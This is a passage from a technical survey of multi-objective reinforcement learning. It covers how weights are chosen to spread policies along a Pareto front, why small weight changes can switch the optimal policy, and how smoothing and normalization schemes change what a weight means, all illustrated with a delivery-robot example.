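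Several recent reinforcement learning methods also look for gaps but handle them differently. *Population-Free Pareto Tracking for Sample-Efficient Multi-Policy MORL* (2025) finds the sparsest regions of the front and trains new policies for them with adjusted weights, rather than just picking policies from its archive, which may have the same gaps. *PA2D-MORL* (2026) pairs policies and trains the two in each pair in opposite directions to fill the gaps.

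*Post Hoc Extraction of Pareto Fronts for Continuous Control* (2026) starts from policies already trained on single objectives. Its method picks a gap in the front at random, favouring longer gaps, and uses the average of the neighbouring value vectors as the preference for a new policy. That average is not always a good set of weights. For the last gap on the front in the worked example, the average is (0.875, 0.219), which normalizes to weights of 0.8 and 0.2. Fully optimizing a weighted sum with those weights would select the endpoint.

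These methods avoid runs that an even grid would waste on duplicates, but they need accurate estimates of each policy's returns, since noise in the estimates can look like a gap in the front. Zhang and colleagues also note that adjusting weights by rules of thumb, such as removing the most crowded solution and adding one in the sparsest region, performs poorly in some cases.

### Linear support

Of the weights at which the best policies found so far tie, linear support next tries the one where a new policy could improve the weighted sum most. With the delivery robot, runs at weights of 1 and 0 on deliveries would find policy A, which hurries, and policy C, which stays parked. These tie at 4/9, so the method trains there next and finds policy B, which takes care at crossings. B ties with C at 1/3 and with A at 5/9, and runs at those weights find nothing better. If each run finds the optimum,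 these five runs find all three policies and show that no other policy is best at any weight.

*Preference-Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Tactical Decision Making in Heavy-Duty Vehicles* (2026) uses this approach for trucks and combines it with reuse of what earlier policies have learned. Linear support suits a designer who wants the best available weighted sum at every weight. It isn't designed to produce even spacing, which helps explain why its longest gap on Deep Sea Treasure was 27 times its shortest, even though its hypervolume was close to SURF's. The runs must also be done largely in sequence because each choice of weight depends on earlier results.

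### Learning which weights give even spacing

SURF estimates the traversal speed and corrects for it. It begins with an even grid of weights and trains each policy for a limited number of steps. It then adds up the straight-line distances between neighbouring value vectors to estimate the fraction of the front covered up to each weight, and inverts this relation to find the weights for evenly spaced fractions. The policies resume training with the new weights, and the cycle repeats. Each round moves only part of the way towards the new estimate, to limit the effect of unfinished training.

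For ten equal segments of the front in the worked example, the method should approach weights that increase by 0.23 in the first step and by only 0.016 in the last, with none above 2/3.

Jiang and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the error in the estimated fractions shrinks to a floor proportional to 1/N², where N is the number of segments. In theory, the total work exceeds that of an even grid by a factor that grows only with the logarithm of N, but the designer has to coordinate many rounds of training (30 for Deep Sea Treasure). The proof also requires a smooth front, so it does not cover fronts made of isolated points. The number of policies becomes a problem with more objectives, because under the error rate in *SURFACE*, halving the error takes about 1.4 times as many weights with two objectives but 5.7 times as many with six.

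In *Gliding over the Pareto Front with Uniform Designs* (2024), Zhang, Li and colleagues train a neural network to predict the value vector that each set of weights will produce, and choose weights that make the closest pair of predicted vectors as far apart as possible. With two objectives and a connected front, the ideal solution includes both endpoints and has equal gaps between neighboring vectors. The network avoids repeated optimization while the weights are adjusted, but it has to be fitted to solutions and refitted as new ones arrive. Jiang and colleagues found the method slower than SURF on Deep Sea Treasure, and left it and linear support out of their language-model experiment because both required too much computation.

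Training one model for each objective and averaging their parameters in different proportions takes much less compute. On Deep Sea Treasure, this gave almost perfectly even spacing, with a ratio of 1.04, but the resulting policies fell short of the front. Even spacing is of little use unless the solutions are also good. On the summarization task, the spacing was far less even, with a ratio of 161.

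### Even in which units?

Distances between value vectors depend on units, just as weighted sums do. SURF measures the straight-line distance between pairs of expected returns, so on Deep Sea Treasure it combines treasure value and time into one length. On the front in the worked example, the policy halfway along the curve has f₁ = 0.61. Multiplying f₁ by 10 moves the halfway policy to f₁ = 0.50 in the original units, and multiplying f₂ by 10 instead moves it to f₁ = 0.70. Each of these policies is the correct midpoint under its own scaling. Normal-boundary intersection avoids this problem by measuring positions relative to the ends of the front, but those positions then depend on the objectives' ranges.

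The designer may not want evenly spaced solutions, whatever units the objectives are measured in. Jiang, Sattigeri and Chen treat even spacing as one possible target and let the designer ask for more solutions in some regions of the front than in others. For example, an operator who will never accept a dangerous robot has little use for policies at the dangerous end of the front.

An even grid of weights can also be the right choice. Suppose a company is training policies for many customers, whose own weights on f₁ are spread evenly between 0 and 1. On the front in the worked example, a third of them would want the endpoint policy, and only about 12 per cent would want any other policy in the half of the front nearest that endpoint. Filling that half with evenly spaced policies would serve few customers, but it would help a decision-maker who has no weights in mind and wants to see what is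 possible.

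## Why a small change of weight can switch the policy

On a smooth front, a small change of weight moves the solution along the curve. The delivery robot has only three policies, so a small change either leaves its policy unchanged or switches it to another, as happened when w, the weight on deliveries, rose from 0.55 to 0.56. The table gives the scores at both weights for policy A, which hurries, and policy B, which takes care at crossings. Policy C, which stays parked, never scores highest in this range.

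| w | Score of A | Score of B | Policy chosen | Deliveries | Safety score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.34 | 3.40 | 5.34 | B | 6 | 5 |
| 0.45 | 4.50 | 5.45 | B | 6 | 5 |
| 0.55 | 5.50 | 5.55 | B | 6 | 5 |
| 0.56 | 5.60 | 5.56 | A | 10 | 0 |

### A continuous score and a discontinuous policy

The best weighted score changes only slightly at the switch, from 5.55 to 5.60. Each policy's score is a straight line in w, and the best score at any w is given by the highest line there. The lines for A and B cross at the breakpoint, 5/9, so the best score doesn't jump when the policy switches. *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) derives the general result that the best weighted value is a convex, continuous and piecewise linear function of the weights.

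The slope of a policy's line is its deliveries minus its safety score, which is 1 for B and 10 for A. At a weight of 5/9, the slope of the best score jumps from 1 to 10, and the values of the separate objectives change with it. An engineer who plots only the total score against the weight will see a slight bend where the robot stops taking care at crossings.

A small change of weight can switch the optimal policy even when the value function is continuous. *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) assumes that the optimal policy at any weight remains optimal at all sufficiently close weights, and cites the continuity of the value function as the reason. The robot's value function is continuous, but the assumption fails at weights 1/3 and 5/9. It also fails at every weight that selects a point on the curved part of a smooth front, because any change of weight there selects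 a slightly different policy.

### How far apart the neighbouring policies are

The size of a jump depends on which policies are next to each other on the front. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (Luo and Pappas, 2026) derives the shape of the front for problems with finitely many states and actions, where each objective is a long-run average and every policy is assumed to eventually settle into a single recurring set of states. The front then consists of flat pieces that meet at corners. Each corner belongs to a deterministic policy, and the policies at neighbouring corners choose different actions in only one state.

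When a change of weight alters the policy in only one state, the effect can be mild. In one example, a sensor reports on a mechanical system over a channel that delivers 30 per cent of its messages, and the designer sets a penalty per transmission to balance estimation error against communication. Every optimal policy transmits once the time since the last successful update reaches some threshold. One threshold is optimal for every penalty between 108.7 and 178.1, so the designer could raise the penalty by 60 per cent from the bottom of that interval without changing the policy. Just outside the interval, the sensor starts to transmit slightly earlier or later.

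But a different action in one state can also lead the robot along a different path. Policies A and B might differ only in what the robot does at a crossing, and that is enough to remove the whole safety score.

The robot can reach outcomes between two corners by mixing policies. If it follows A on half its shifts and B on the other half, it averages 8 deliveries and a safety score of 2.5. Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, prove that with stochastic policies the achievable value vectors form a convex set, so in their setting (finite states and actions, discounted rewards and no time limit) every point on the front is optimal for some weights. This helps less in practice because almost all weights still select a corner, as on the flat front described earlier. At the exact breakpoint the mixtures all tie, so a learning algorithm may return any of them, and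 a tiny error in the weight leads back to a corner.

A designer who wants the mixture can build it directly from the two policies. Luo and Pappas give a formula for doing this with a coin flip in the single state where the policies differ. The coin's probabilities must account for how often each policy visits that state. If the robot reaches crossings twice as often when it hurries, it must hurry at two thirds of them to spend half its time under each policy.

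### Whether the designer should mind

Near a breakpoint, choosing the wrong policy barely lowers the weighted score. At w = 0.56, B scores 0.04 points less than A, a difference of less than 1 per cent. A designer whose preferences truly match a weight of 5/9 values five safety points and four deliveries equally, and so should not care which policy training returns. On this view, a designer alarmed by the jump has stated the wrong weights.

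The reply holds for someone who has a constant exchange rate and knows what it is. It still holds if the weight is slightly wrong, because the loss grows in proportion to the error. If the right weight is 0.50 and the designer enters 0.56, the robot hurries, which loses half a point out of 5.5 when scored with the right weight.

This does not apply to a designer whose exchange rate varies. The designer described earlier, who valued the first few safety points most, considered B worth 18.5 deliveries and A worth 10. To that designer, switching from B to A is a loss worth 8.5 deliveries, even though the weighted sum rises slightly. The same problem arises if the safety score must stay above a legal minimum that the weighted sum leaves out.

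A breakpoint can also move while the weight stays the same. Suppose w is 0.55 and an engineer improves the brakes a little, so that hurrying earns a safety score of 0.12 instead of 0. Policy A now scores 5.554, just above B's 5.55. The robot therefore starts to hurry, and the better brakes end up lowering its safety score from 5 to 0.12. This switch follows from the weighted sum the designer specified, but an operator who approved the careful policy may not have expected it.

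### What "The Policy Cliff" proves

*The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) studies how the optimal policy responds to changes in the reward. The theory assumes that the state and action sets are compact (any finite set is), that rewards and transition probabilities vary continuously, and that the discount factor γ is below 1. For a language model with a finite vocabulary and a maximum length, the conditions on states, actions and rewards hold automatically.

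The optimal action value Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. If no reward changes by more than ε, no action value changes by more than ε/(1 − γ), so the values are stable. The policy is also stable if every state has a single best action under the original reward and all nearby ones.

With ties, stability fails. Suppose two or more actions, but finitely many, are equally good in some state, and the policy picks one of them, a₁. Xu shows that an arbitrarily small change in the reward can make another, a₂, the only best action. A direct proof would have to trace how a change in the reward affects all later values. Xu instead works backwards:

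1. Add a small bump ε to the value of a₂ in that state, and nothing to the actions tied with it. Action a₂ is now strictly best.
2. Use the Bellman equation, which says that an action's value is its immediate reward plus γ times the expected best value of the next state, to solve for the reward that would produce these values.
3. Check that this reward differs from the original by at most ε(1 + γ).

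As ε shrinks, the new reward approaches the old one, but the policy still chooses a₂ instead of a₁. Choosing at random among the tied actions does not prevent this jump. If the policy gives each of m tied actions the same probability, the small change moves a share (m − 1)/m of the probability, which is at least half.

Xu extends the result to several rewards, but there the weights stay fixed and the rewards change. The result about stable values also holds for changes of weight, since moving w by δ changes the combined reward at each step by δ times the difference between the two rewards, which is small if δ is. The result about jumps carries over less directly, because its proof can use any change in the reward that breaks the tie, while changing a weight moves the reward in only one direction. With two objectives, a change of weight breaks a tie between two policies exactly when their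 value vectors differ. A and B, which tie at 5/9, meet this condition. Two routes with the same deliveries and the same safety score would tie at every weight.

### How common the jumps are

In *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Function Encoders*, Ingebrand, Zhang and Topcu (2024) describe the relation between rewards and optimal policies as piecewise continuous "with sparse discontinuities", so they expect jumps to be rare. In their example, an agent on a grid receives a reward of cx, where x is its horizontal position. It should go right if c is positive and left if c is negative, whatever the size of c, so the only jump is at c = 0. If one objective rewarded x and another rewarded −x, with weights w and 1 − w, the weighted sum would have c = 2w − 1, and the jump would come at w = 0.5. They say one could contrive problems without this pattern, but they do not observe any in practice.

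Xu considers ties common in language models, where many different answers may be equally good and a pass-or-fail reward gives them all the same score. The two views are compatible because policies with different value vectors tie only at isolated weights, as in the grid world, while correct answers tie at every weight as long as the rewards ignore how the answers differ.

Those persistent ties matter when a designer adds an objective. If only correctness counts, short and long correct answers tie. Even a tiny positive weight on brevity makes the shortest correct answers best, so zero is often a breakpoint for a new objective. Xu cites a method by Aggarwal and Welleck that gives one point for a correct answer and subtracts 0.0003 for every token (a word or part of one) by which the answer misses a requested length. An answer that misses by 1,000 tokens loses 0.3 points, nearly a third of the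 value of being correct, so the length term can be more than the tie-breaker Xu treats it as.

Xu also reports an experiment with a 72-billion-parameter model that handles text and images, trained on separate rewards for safety, human values and general quality. Two versions differed only in a slight change to the safety reward model, but their results diverged across a range of safety and values benchmarks. Removing about 200 ambiguous prompts from the training data also had a large effect. These results fit the theory but are weak evidence for it. Only one model was trained per condition, so ordinary variation between training runs could explain some of the difference, and Xu does not quantify the "slight" change. Xu acknowledges that the theory still lacks systematic empirical tests.

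### Smoothing the switch

Many training algorithms add a term that removes the jump. An entropy bonus rewards the policy for spreading its probability over several actions. A Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty penalizes the policy for departing from a reference policy, which for a language model is usually the model before reinforcement learning. With an entropy bonus, each weight has a single best policy, which changes continuously with the weight. The same is true of a KL penalty if the reference policy gives every action some probability.

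Suppose the robot chooses between A and B at the start of each shift and receives an entropy bonus of strength t, called the temperature. A's weighted score minus B's is 9w − 5, so the best policy chooses A over B with odds exp((9w − 5)/t).

| Temperature t | Chance of A at w = 0.55 | Chance of A at w = 0.56 | Average safety at 0.55 | Average safety at 0.56 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 47.5% | 52.0% | 2.6 | 2.4 |
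| 0.1 | 37.8% | 59.9% | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| 0.01 | 0.7% | 98.2% | 5.0 | 0.1 |
| No bonus | 0% | 100% | 5 | 0 |

The chance of choosing A rises from 10 to 90 per cent over a range of weights about 0.49t wide, where t is the temperature. This range is 0.24 wide at t = 0.5 but only 0.005 wide at t = 0.01, so at the lower temperature the change is in practice a jump, although it is still continuous in principle.

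Xu proves a general version. With an entropy bonus of strength α, if no reward changes by more than ε, the share of probability that moves between actions in any state is at most ε/(2α(1 − γ)). The policy therefore changes continuously with the reward, but the bound may still allow large changes. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.99, the limit is 500ε, so the bound allows a complete switch when the reward changes by only 0.002. Xu's experiment used a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001, so if a change in the optimal policy caused the divergence there, that change was probably steep but continuous.

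With smoothing at a temperature of 0.5, the robot would still hurry on about a quarter of its shifts at w = 0.5, even though B leads by half a point. Its average safety score of 2.6 would come from taking care on some shifts and none on others, not from being moderately careful on all of them. That may be worse than either policy for people who need to predict what the robot will do.

Lu and colleagues use smoothing for a different purpose, to reach the stochastic policies that an ordinary weighted sum can't single out. They add a strongly concave function of the action probabilities, such as entropy, to every objective's reward. This removes the tie along each edge of the front, so a range of weights now selects policies between the corners. They report that their algorithm's results on simulated robot tasks also varied less between random seeds than those of other methods based on weighted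 sums.

A KL penalty can also move the weight at which the policy switches, because it pulls towards a particular reference policy and not towards randomness. According to *On Multi-objective Policy Optimization as a Tool for Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the best policy for a weighted sum then gives each action a probability proportional to its probability under the reference policy multiplied by exp(weighted action value/t), where t is the temperature. If the robot's reference policy chooses B nine times out of ten and t is 0.5, A and B become equally likely at w = 0.68 instead of 0.56. Two developers who start from different models can therefore get different trade-offs from the same weights, rewards and penalty.

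### The absolute scale of the rewards

Without an entropy bonus or a KL penalty, only the ratios of the weights matter, but with either term, the overall size of the rewards matters too. If the designer multiplies both of the robot's rewards by 50, A's lead becomes 50(9w − 5), and a temperature of 0.5 has the effect of 0.01 in the original units. The exchange rate between the rewards stays the same, but the policy now switches almost abruptly as w changes, as in the third row of the table, instead of gradually, as in the first.

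The earlier rule for changing units can also have this effect. When the designer rescored each delivery as 100 points, the rule's final step rescaled the weights to sum to one again, which multiplied the whole score by 1.98. This is harmless when the policy simply maximizes the score. With an entropy bonus, it is equivalent to roughly halving the temperature t, so the designer must also multiply t by 1.98 or skip the final step.

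Weights of 0.55 and 0.45 give the same exchange rate between objectives as weights of 5.5 and 4.5, but the two pairs may produce different policies. The ratio between the weights sets the trade-off, and their overall size relative to the temperature sets how strictly the policy follows it. A record of the weights therefore needs to include the strength of the entropy bonus or KL penalty and, for a KL penalty, the reference policy.

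### What training adds

These results describe optimal policies, which training only approximates. Learners estimate returns from samples, and near a breakpoint they must detect a very small difference. Suppose the robot's weighted score varies from shift to shift with a standard deviation of 2 under either policy. At w = 0.45, B's lead is 0.95, and about 36 shifts under each policy are enough to make the lead twice its standard error. At w = 0.55, the lead is 0.05, and reaching the same ratio takes 12,800 shifts under each.

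Two runs with identical weights may therefore end with different policies. Averaged over many runs, the switch would look gradual, even though each run produced either A or B. Xu suggests that noise from sampling and stochastic updates acts as a constant small disturbance of this kind, which can cause drift during training and differences between runs. The theory doesn't model this noise.

Function approximation adds a different error. A developer can train a single neural network that takes the weights as an input, instead of one policy per weight. The network's output tends to change gradually with the weights, which suits a smooth front better than a jump. In *GraphAllocBench*, where an agent allocates resources to production, problems with abrupt reward functions gave more variable results and worse approximations of the front than a smooth problem with the same structure. One objective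 gave no reward until production passed five units. The agent should have either passed that threshold or produced nothing, but it sometimes produced too little to get any reward and wasted the resources. Near a breakpoint, an action between those of the two neighboring policies can therefore be worse than either.

A trained network may even respond to a weight change in the wrong direction. With two objectives, an exactly optimal policy cannot do this. The best score is convex in w, so its slope never falls as w rises, and a higher weight on deliveries never leads to fewer deliveries. In *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning*, de las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues (2026) trained weight-conditioned agents on three games with three objectives each. In Snake, the return on one objective tended to fall as its weight rose, and in other games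 some returns stopped changing beyond a certain weight. An optimal policy would also plateau between breakpoints. The reversal is harder to explain as optimal behavior, though it could be optimal when three weights vary together. The researchers suggest that the reward design may be at fault.

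## Normalization schemes and what each makes a weight depend on

Many designers normalize the objectives before weighting them, so that a reward counted in thousands doesn't swamp one counted in tenths. Most schemes subtract a reference value aₖ from each objective and divide by a scale sₖ:

normalized Vₖ = (Vₖ − aₖ)/sₖ

The designer then applies weights uₖ to the normalized values. The reference values add the same constant to every policy's score, so they don't affect how the policies rank. The ranking is the same as under a weighted sum of the raw values with weights proportional to uₖ/sₖ. The designer is still setting exchange rates between objectives, but each rate now depends partly on sₖ, and the schemes differ in what determines the scales.

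The delivery robot's policies, with their deliveries and safety points in parentheses, were A, which hurries (10, 0), B, which takes care at crossings (6, 5), and C, which stays parked (0, 8). With equal weights on the normalized objectives, one safety point is worth D/S deliveries, where D and S are the scales used to normalize deliveries and safety. Policy A is selected when D/S is below 0.8, B when it is between 0.8 and 2, and C when it is above 2.

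### Fixed references

The simplest scheme divides each objective by a constant the designer picks in advance, such as 10 deliveries for one objective and 8 safety points for another. The designer needs no training data, only a judgement about what counts as a large amount of each objective. Each weight is then the value placed on that amount. If someone changes the unit of a reward, they must convert the constant too.

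Sometimes the designer can calculate the best possible score and divide by it. *Sparsity-Driven Plasticity in Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does this to compare performance across grid-world tasks, though not to weight objectives. A successful agent scores 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken/steps allowed), and a failed one scores 0. If the shortest route takes 10 of 100 allowed steps, the best possible score is 0.91, and dividing by 0.91 gives a perfect agent a score of 1. Few objectives have a maximum this easy to calculate.

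When the maximum is unknown, the absolute return of a trained policy can be used as the divisor instead, as in *MORAL*. This requires no extra training there, because learning the rewards from experts' demonstrations already produces a policy that imitates each expert. The divisor also adjusts automatically when an objective's unit changes. A weight is then the value of the amount of the objective that the reference policy earns, so it depends on how good that policy is. If the robot's specialists were A, with 10 deliveries, and C, with 8 safety points, equal weights would value a safety point at 1.25 deliveries. If the safety specialist had learned to earn only 4 points, a safety point would be worth 2.5 deliveries and the robot would stay parked. In *MORAL*, people's choices can compensate for this because the system infers the weights from them after normalizing, but a designer who sets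 the weights by hand gets no such correction.

Dividing by a return also makes the trade-off depend on where the objective's zero lies. Suppose the safety scale started at 100, so that the three policies scored 100, 105 and 108. The safety specialist would then earn 108, a safety point would be worth 0.09 deliveries, and the robot would hurry. Adding a constant to every policy's return doesn't change which policy an ordinary weighted sum prefers, but here it changes the divisor.

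Some schemes only subtract. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, adjust each reward r of a language model to

r − β log E[exp(r/β)]

where β is the strength of the KL penalty and E is the average over the reference model's answers to the same prompt. They describe this as projecting the rewards onto a shared scale, and prove that the adjusted rewards have overlapping ranges. But the adjustment is the same for every answer to a prompt, so with fixed weights it leaves the best policy unchanged. If a developer multiplies one reward by ten, its effective weight still rises tenfold. The adjustment does matter in the paper's main setting, which maximizes the lowest of several rewards, because without it a reward that was always lower than the rest would decide everything.

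### Min-max normalization

Min-max normalization uses the two ends of each objective's range on the Pareto front:

normalized Vₖ = (Vₖ − nadirₖ)/(utopiaₖ − nadirₖ)

The utopia point holds the best value of each objective taken separately, and the nadir point holds each objective's worst value on the Pareto front. The denominator is the range Rₖ between these two values, so a normalized weight of uₖ equals a raw weight of uₖ/Rₖ, up to a common factor. Changing an objective's unit or adding a constant to all its returns does not affect the normalized values, because the change of unit scales the numerator and denominator equally and the constant cancels in both.

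The robot's utopia point is (10, 8) and its nadir point is (0, 0). The normalized value vectors are (1, 0) for A, (0.6, 0.625) for B and (0, 1) for C. If u is the normalized weight on deliveries, B and C tie at u = 0.385, and A and B tie at u = 0.610. With raw weights, these ties are at 0.333 and 0.556. With equal normalized weights, B scores highest, at 0.61 against 0.50 for A and C.

These weights are swing weights. A designer who has judged how much a full swing on each objective is worth over these same ranges should use those values directly as the weights. The risk is in using weights that nobody has judged in this way, such as equal weights chosen because they look neutral.

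### An option nobody would choose

Suppose an engineer adds policy D, under which the robot ignores crossings. D makes 11 deliveries and has a safety score of −32. Nobody would pick it, since it makes only one more delivery than A and scores 32 points lower on safety. It is still on the Pareto front because no other policy makes as many deliveries. The ranges are now 11 for deliveries and 40 for safety.

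| Policy | Normalized values without D | Score at equal weights | Normalized values with D | Score at equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 0.50 | (0.91, 0.80) | 0.85 |
| B | (0.60, 0.63) | 0.61 | (0.55, 0.93) | 0.74 |
| C | (0, 1) | 0.50 | (0, 1) | 0.50 |
| D | – | – | (1, 0) | 0.50 |

The robot now hurries, although policies A and B and the weights have not changed. Policy A looks fairly safe compared with D, and the value of a safety point has fallen from 1.25 deliveries to 0.275.

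The formula is defensible if the designer restates the weights whenever a range changes. A swing from −32 to 8 is much larger than a swing from 0 to 8, so a designer who understands swing weights would raise the weight on safety, and a weight of 0.82 would restore the old exchange rate exactly. But the designer has to notice that the range has changed. Software that recomputes the ranges and keeps the old weights changes the trade-off without warning.

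Using the nadir point does protect against bad options. The textbook *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) distinguishes the nadir point, which covers only the front, from a point that takes the worst value of each objective over everything achievable. Suppose a broken policy makes 5 deliveries with a safety score of −32. B beats it on both objectives, so the broken policy is not on the front and doesn't affect the nadir point. If the designer instead used the worst value among all policies tried, the safety range would widen to 40 and a safety point would be worth 0.25 deliveries.

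Removing options can distort the trade-off as well. When only two policies remain and each is better on one objective, min-max normalization turns their scores into (1, 0) and (0, 1). The policy that is better on the objective with the larger weight is then chosen, however small its advantage. For example, suppose a robot must choose between 100 deliveries with a safety score of 4.9 and 5 deliveries with a safety score of 5. With a normalized weight of 0.51 on safety, it chooses the second and gives up 95 deliveries for 0.1 points of safety.

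### Estimating the nadir point

A designer can find the utopia point by training one policy for each objective alone. With two objectives, the same policies also give the nadir point. *Pareto Set Characterization in Constrained Multiobjective Optimization and the COBI Problem Generator* (2026) proves that the worst value of each objective on the front occurs at the policy that is best on the other. In the robot example, policy A has the worst safety score on the front and C makes the fewest deliveries.

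The two policies must themselves lie on the front, and training on a single objective does not guarantee this. When an agent is trained only on deliveries, safety does not affect its reward. If two policies tied for the most deliveries, with safety scores of 0 and −32, training could return either, and the second would make the safety range five times as wide.

With three or more objectives, training on each one separately is no longer enough, even if every run finds the right policy. Suppose the robot is also scored on the battery charge left at the end of a shift, and four policies are available.

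| Policy | Deliveries | Safety | Battery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best on deliveries | 10 | 4 | 4 |
| Best on safety | 4 | 10 | 4 |
| Best on battery | 4 | 4 | 10 |
| Compromise | 8 | 8 | 1 |

All four policies are on the front. The lowest battery score among the three specialists is 4, which gives a range of 6. The compromise policy drains the battery further, so the true range is 9. A designer who used the specialists' range would give each battery point one and a half times the intended value. To catch the error, the designer would have to find the compromise policy. In general, the only sure way to find the worst value on a front is to explore the front, which is often the problem the weights were supposed to help solve.

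### Standard deviations and quartiles

A z-score can be computed without knowing the extreme returns. It subtracts the mean μ of a sample of returns from each return G and divides by the sample's standard deviation σ. *K-Score* (2026) gives the usual form, (G − μ)/(σ + ε), where the small constant ε prevents division by zero. Apart from the effect of ε, the result does not depend on the returns' unit or zero point. A weight is then the value placed on one standard deviation, which is close to interpreting it as influence on training. The weight's meaning also depends on which behaviours are in the sample and how often each occurs. Some language-model methods compute the mean and standard deviation separately for each group of answers to a prompt.

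Kanazawa and Gupta (2023), in *Latent-Conditioned Policy Gradient for Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compare z-scores with a more robust version:

(G − median)/interquartile range

The interquartile range is the width of the middle half of the sample. Their method doesn't use weights, but it still needs comparable scales because it measures how far each return is from the current front. They found the robust version the most useful because it stays stable when a fatal failure, such as a robot falling over, produces a large negative reward.

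The robot example illustrates this effect on an exchange rate. The robot works nine shifts, three under each of policies A, B and C, and each shift is assumed to earn exactly its policy's expected return. It then works one shift under D.

| Scale | Deliveries per safety point, nine shifts | Policy | With one shift of D | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 10 and 8 | 1.25 | B | 1.25 | B |
| Sample minimum to maximum | 1.25 | B | 0.28 | A |
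| Standard deviation | 1.25 | B | 0.38 | A |
| Interquartile range | 1.25 | B | 1.17 | B |

One reckless shift in ten is enough to make hurrying score higher under z-score normalization. The accident in that shift increases the standard deviation of the safety scores, so each safety point counts for less. If the interquartile range is used instead, the accident barely affects the scale, and the reckless shift still gets a very low score.

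The same property is a defect when the objective consists of rare events. If a reservoir floods in 5 per cent of runs and the flood penalty is zero otherwise, the penalty's interquartile range is zero and cannot be used as a divisor. Kanazawa and Gupta describe a related problem, in which most returns cluster around one locally optimal solution and both the standard deviation and the interquartile range are close to zero. In that case they recommend dividing by the maximum minus the minimum.

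### Statistics that move during training

Software often computes these statistics during training. Murillo-González, Ali and Liu (2026), in *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*, normalize each return with running estimates of the lowest and highest returns observed so far. They combine the normalized returns with a smoothed Tchebycheff rule. If they used a weighted sum instead, each weight would be the value placed on moving its objective from the lowest return observed so far to the highest.

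A range set by the lowest and highest values seen so far can widen but never narrow. If the robot has one very unsafe shift in its first hour of training, the safety range stays at 40 until training ends. A second run that happens to avoid the accident trains with a different exchange rate between objectives, so the meaning of the weights depends on the random seed.

Statistics computed only from recent data avoid this, but they make the value of a safety point change during training, even though the designer's weights stay equal. Early in training, while reckless shifts are common, a safety point may be worth 0.28 deliveries, and the robot learns to hurry. Once those shifts have left the window, a safety point is again worth 1.25 deliveries, which favours taking care. Suppose the robot now mostly follows B, and its remaining variation has a standard deviation of 2 deliveries and 0.5 safety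 points. With z-scores, a safety point is then worth 4 deliveries, which favours staying parked.

*K-Score* identifies a similar difficulty in single-objective training. Running statistics depend on the decay rate or window size, and they become unreliable when the reward distribution changes, as it does whenever the policy improves. The paper replaces them with a Kalman filter, which tracks a changing signal and the uncertainty of the estimate. This may give steadier estimates, but if the spread of returns really changes, a normalizer that tracks it accurately will still change the exchange rate between objectives.

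*Momba* (Štafa, Heiskanen and colleagues, 2026) trains one network for all weights. The network predicts the distribution of the weighted return over a fixed interval, so the returns have to fit inside that interval. Single-objective algorithms commonly ensure this by dividing rewards by the running standard deviation of returns. With several objectives, the size of the return can vary greatly with the weights, so *Momba* uses another running statistic and divides each objective's reward by the largest return encountered for that objective. A weight then represents the value of going from zero to the best return so far. As with the reference policy's return, this depends on the objective's zero point. A cost whose best return is close to zero would need a different divisor, such as its largest absolute value.

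Dividing rewards is safer than centring them, because subtracting the average reward at every step can change which policy is best when episodes vary in length. Dividing the resulting total by a standard deviation does not undo this.

A designer can also keep training signals at a steady size without changing how the rewards trade off against each other. Standard software rescales advantages to unit variance in each batch, and *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2025) points out that doing this separately for each reward would erase their relative sizes. Its method centres each advantage and then divides all of them by the standard deviation of their sum. If the deliveries and safety advantages have standard deviations of 4 and 1 and vary independently, the common divisor is √17, or about 4.1. The rescaled standard deviations are 0.97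 and 0.24, still in a 4:1 ratio, whereas separate normalization would make both equal to 1. The common divisor changes during training, which also changes the strength of any entropy bonus relative to the rewards.

### PopArt

Adaptive normalization was used earlier to help predict returns. *MO-GRPO* traces it to van Hasselt and colleagues, who in 2016 normalized the targets of a value network online so that it could learn returns of very different magnitudes. The method became known as PopArt. The network outputs a normalized prediction n, and σn + μ gives the prediction in the original units, where μ and σ are running estimates of the mean and standard deviation of the targets.

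Whenever μ and σ change, the recovered predictions would jump. PopArt prevents this by correcting the network's last layer at the same moment. If that layer computes n = mh + b from its input h, and the new statistics are μ′ and σ′, the corrected parameters are

m′ = mσ/σ′ and b′ = (σb + μ − μ′)/σ′

Suppose a state's predicted return is 14, with μ = 10 and σ = 2, so n = 2. If σ rises to 4, the correction changes n to 1, and the prediction stays at 14.

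Under PopArt, the meaning of a weight depends on which values the policy uses. If the designer applies weights to the recovered predictions, they remain exchange rates between raw units, and PopArt affects only how well the network learns. If the designer applies them to the normalized predictions or to advantages divided by σ, they behave like weights on running z-scores and drift in the same way.

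### Normalizing among similar weights

A more recent scheme computes the range separately for each region of the weight space. Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2024) developed it in *MODULI* for learning from recorded trajectories, each labelled with the weights its policy was following. Their model receives a set of weights and a target return for each objective, and generates a trajectory to match them.

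With min-max normalization over the whole dataset, a user who wants the best possible behaviour would set every target to 1. No policy can reach all those targets when the objectives conflict. For example, a robot can't match the fastest run and the most economical run at once. Yuan and colleagues instead take the minimum and maximum only over trajectories whose weights lie within a distance ε of the given weights. A target of 1 then means the best return that policies with similar weights achieved.

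They compared the two schemes on recordings of two simulated robots controlled by expert policies and by deliberately degraded ones. Normalizing over the whole dataset gave between 20 and 48 per cent less hypervolume than the neighbourhood scheme. They also trained a network to predict the best return for any weights. It worked about as well on the expert data but somewhat worse on the degraded data, where it had few good trajectories to learn from. *Foundation Pareto Flow Policy for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) adopts the neighbourhood scheme for a model trained in several stages and adapted to new robots.

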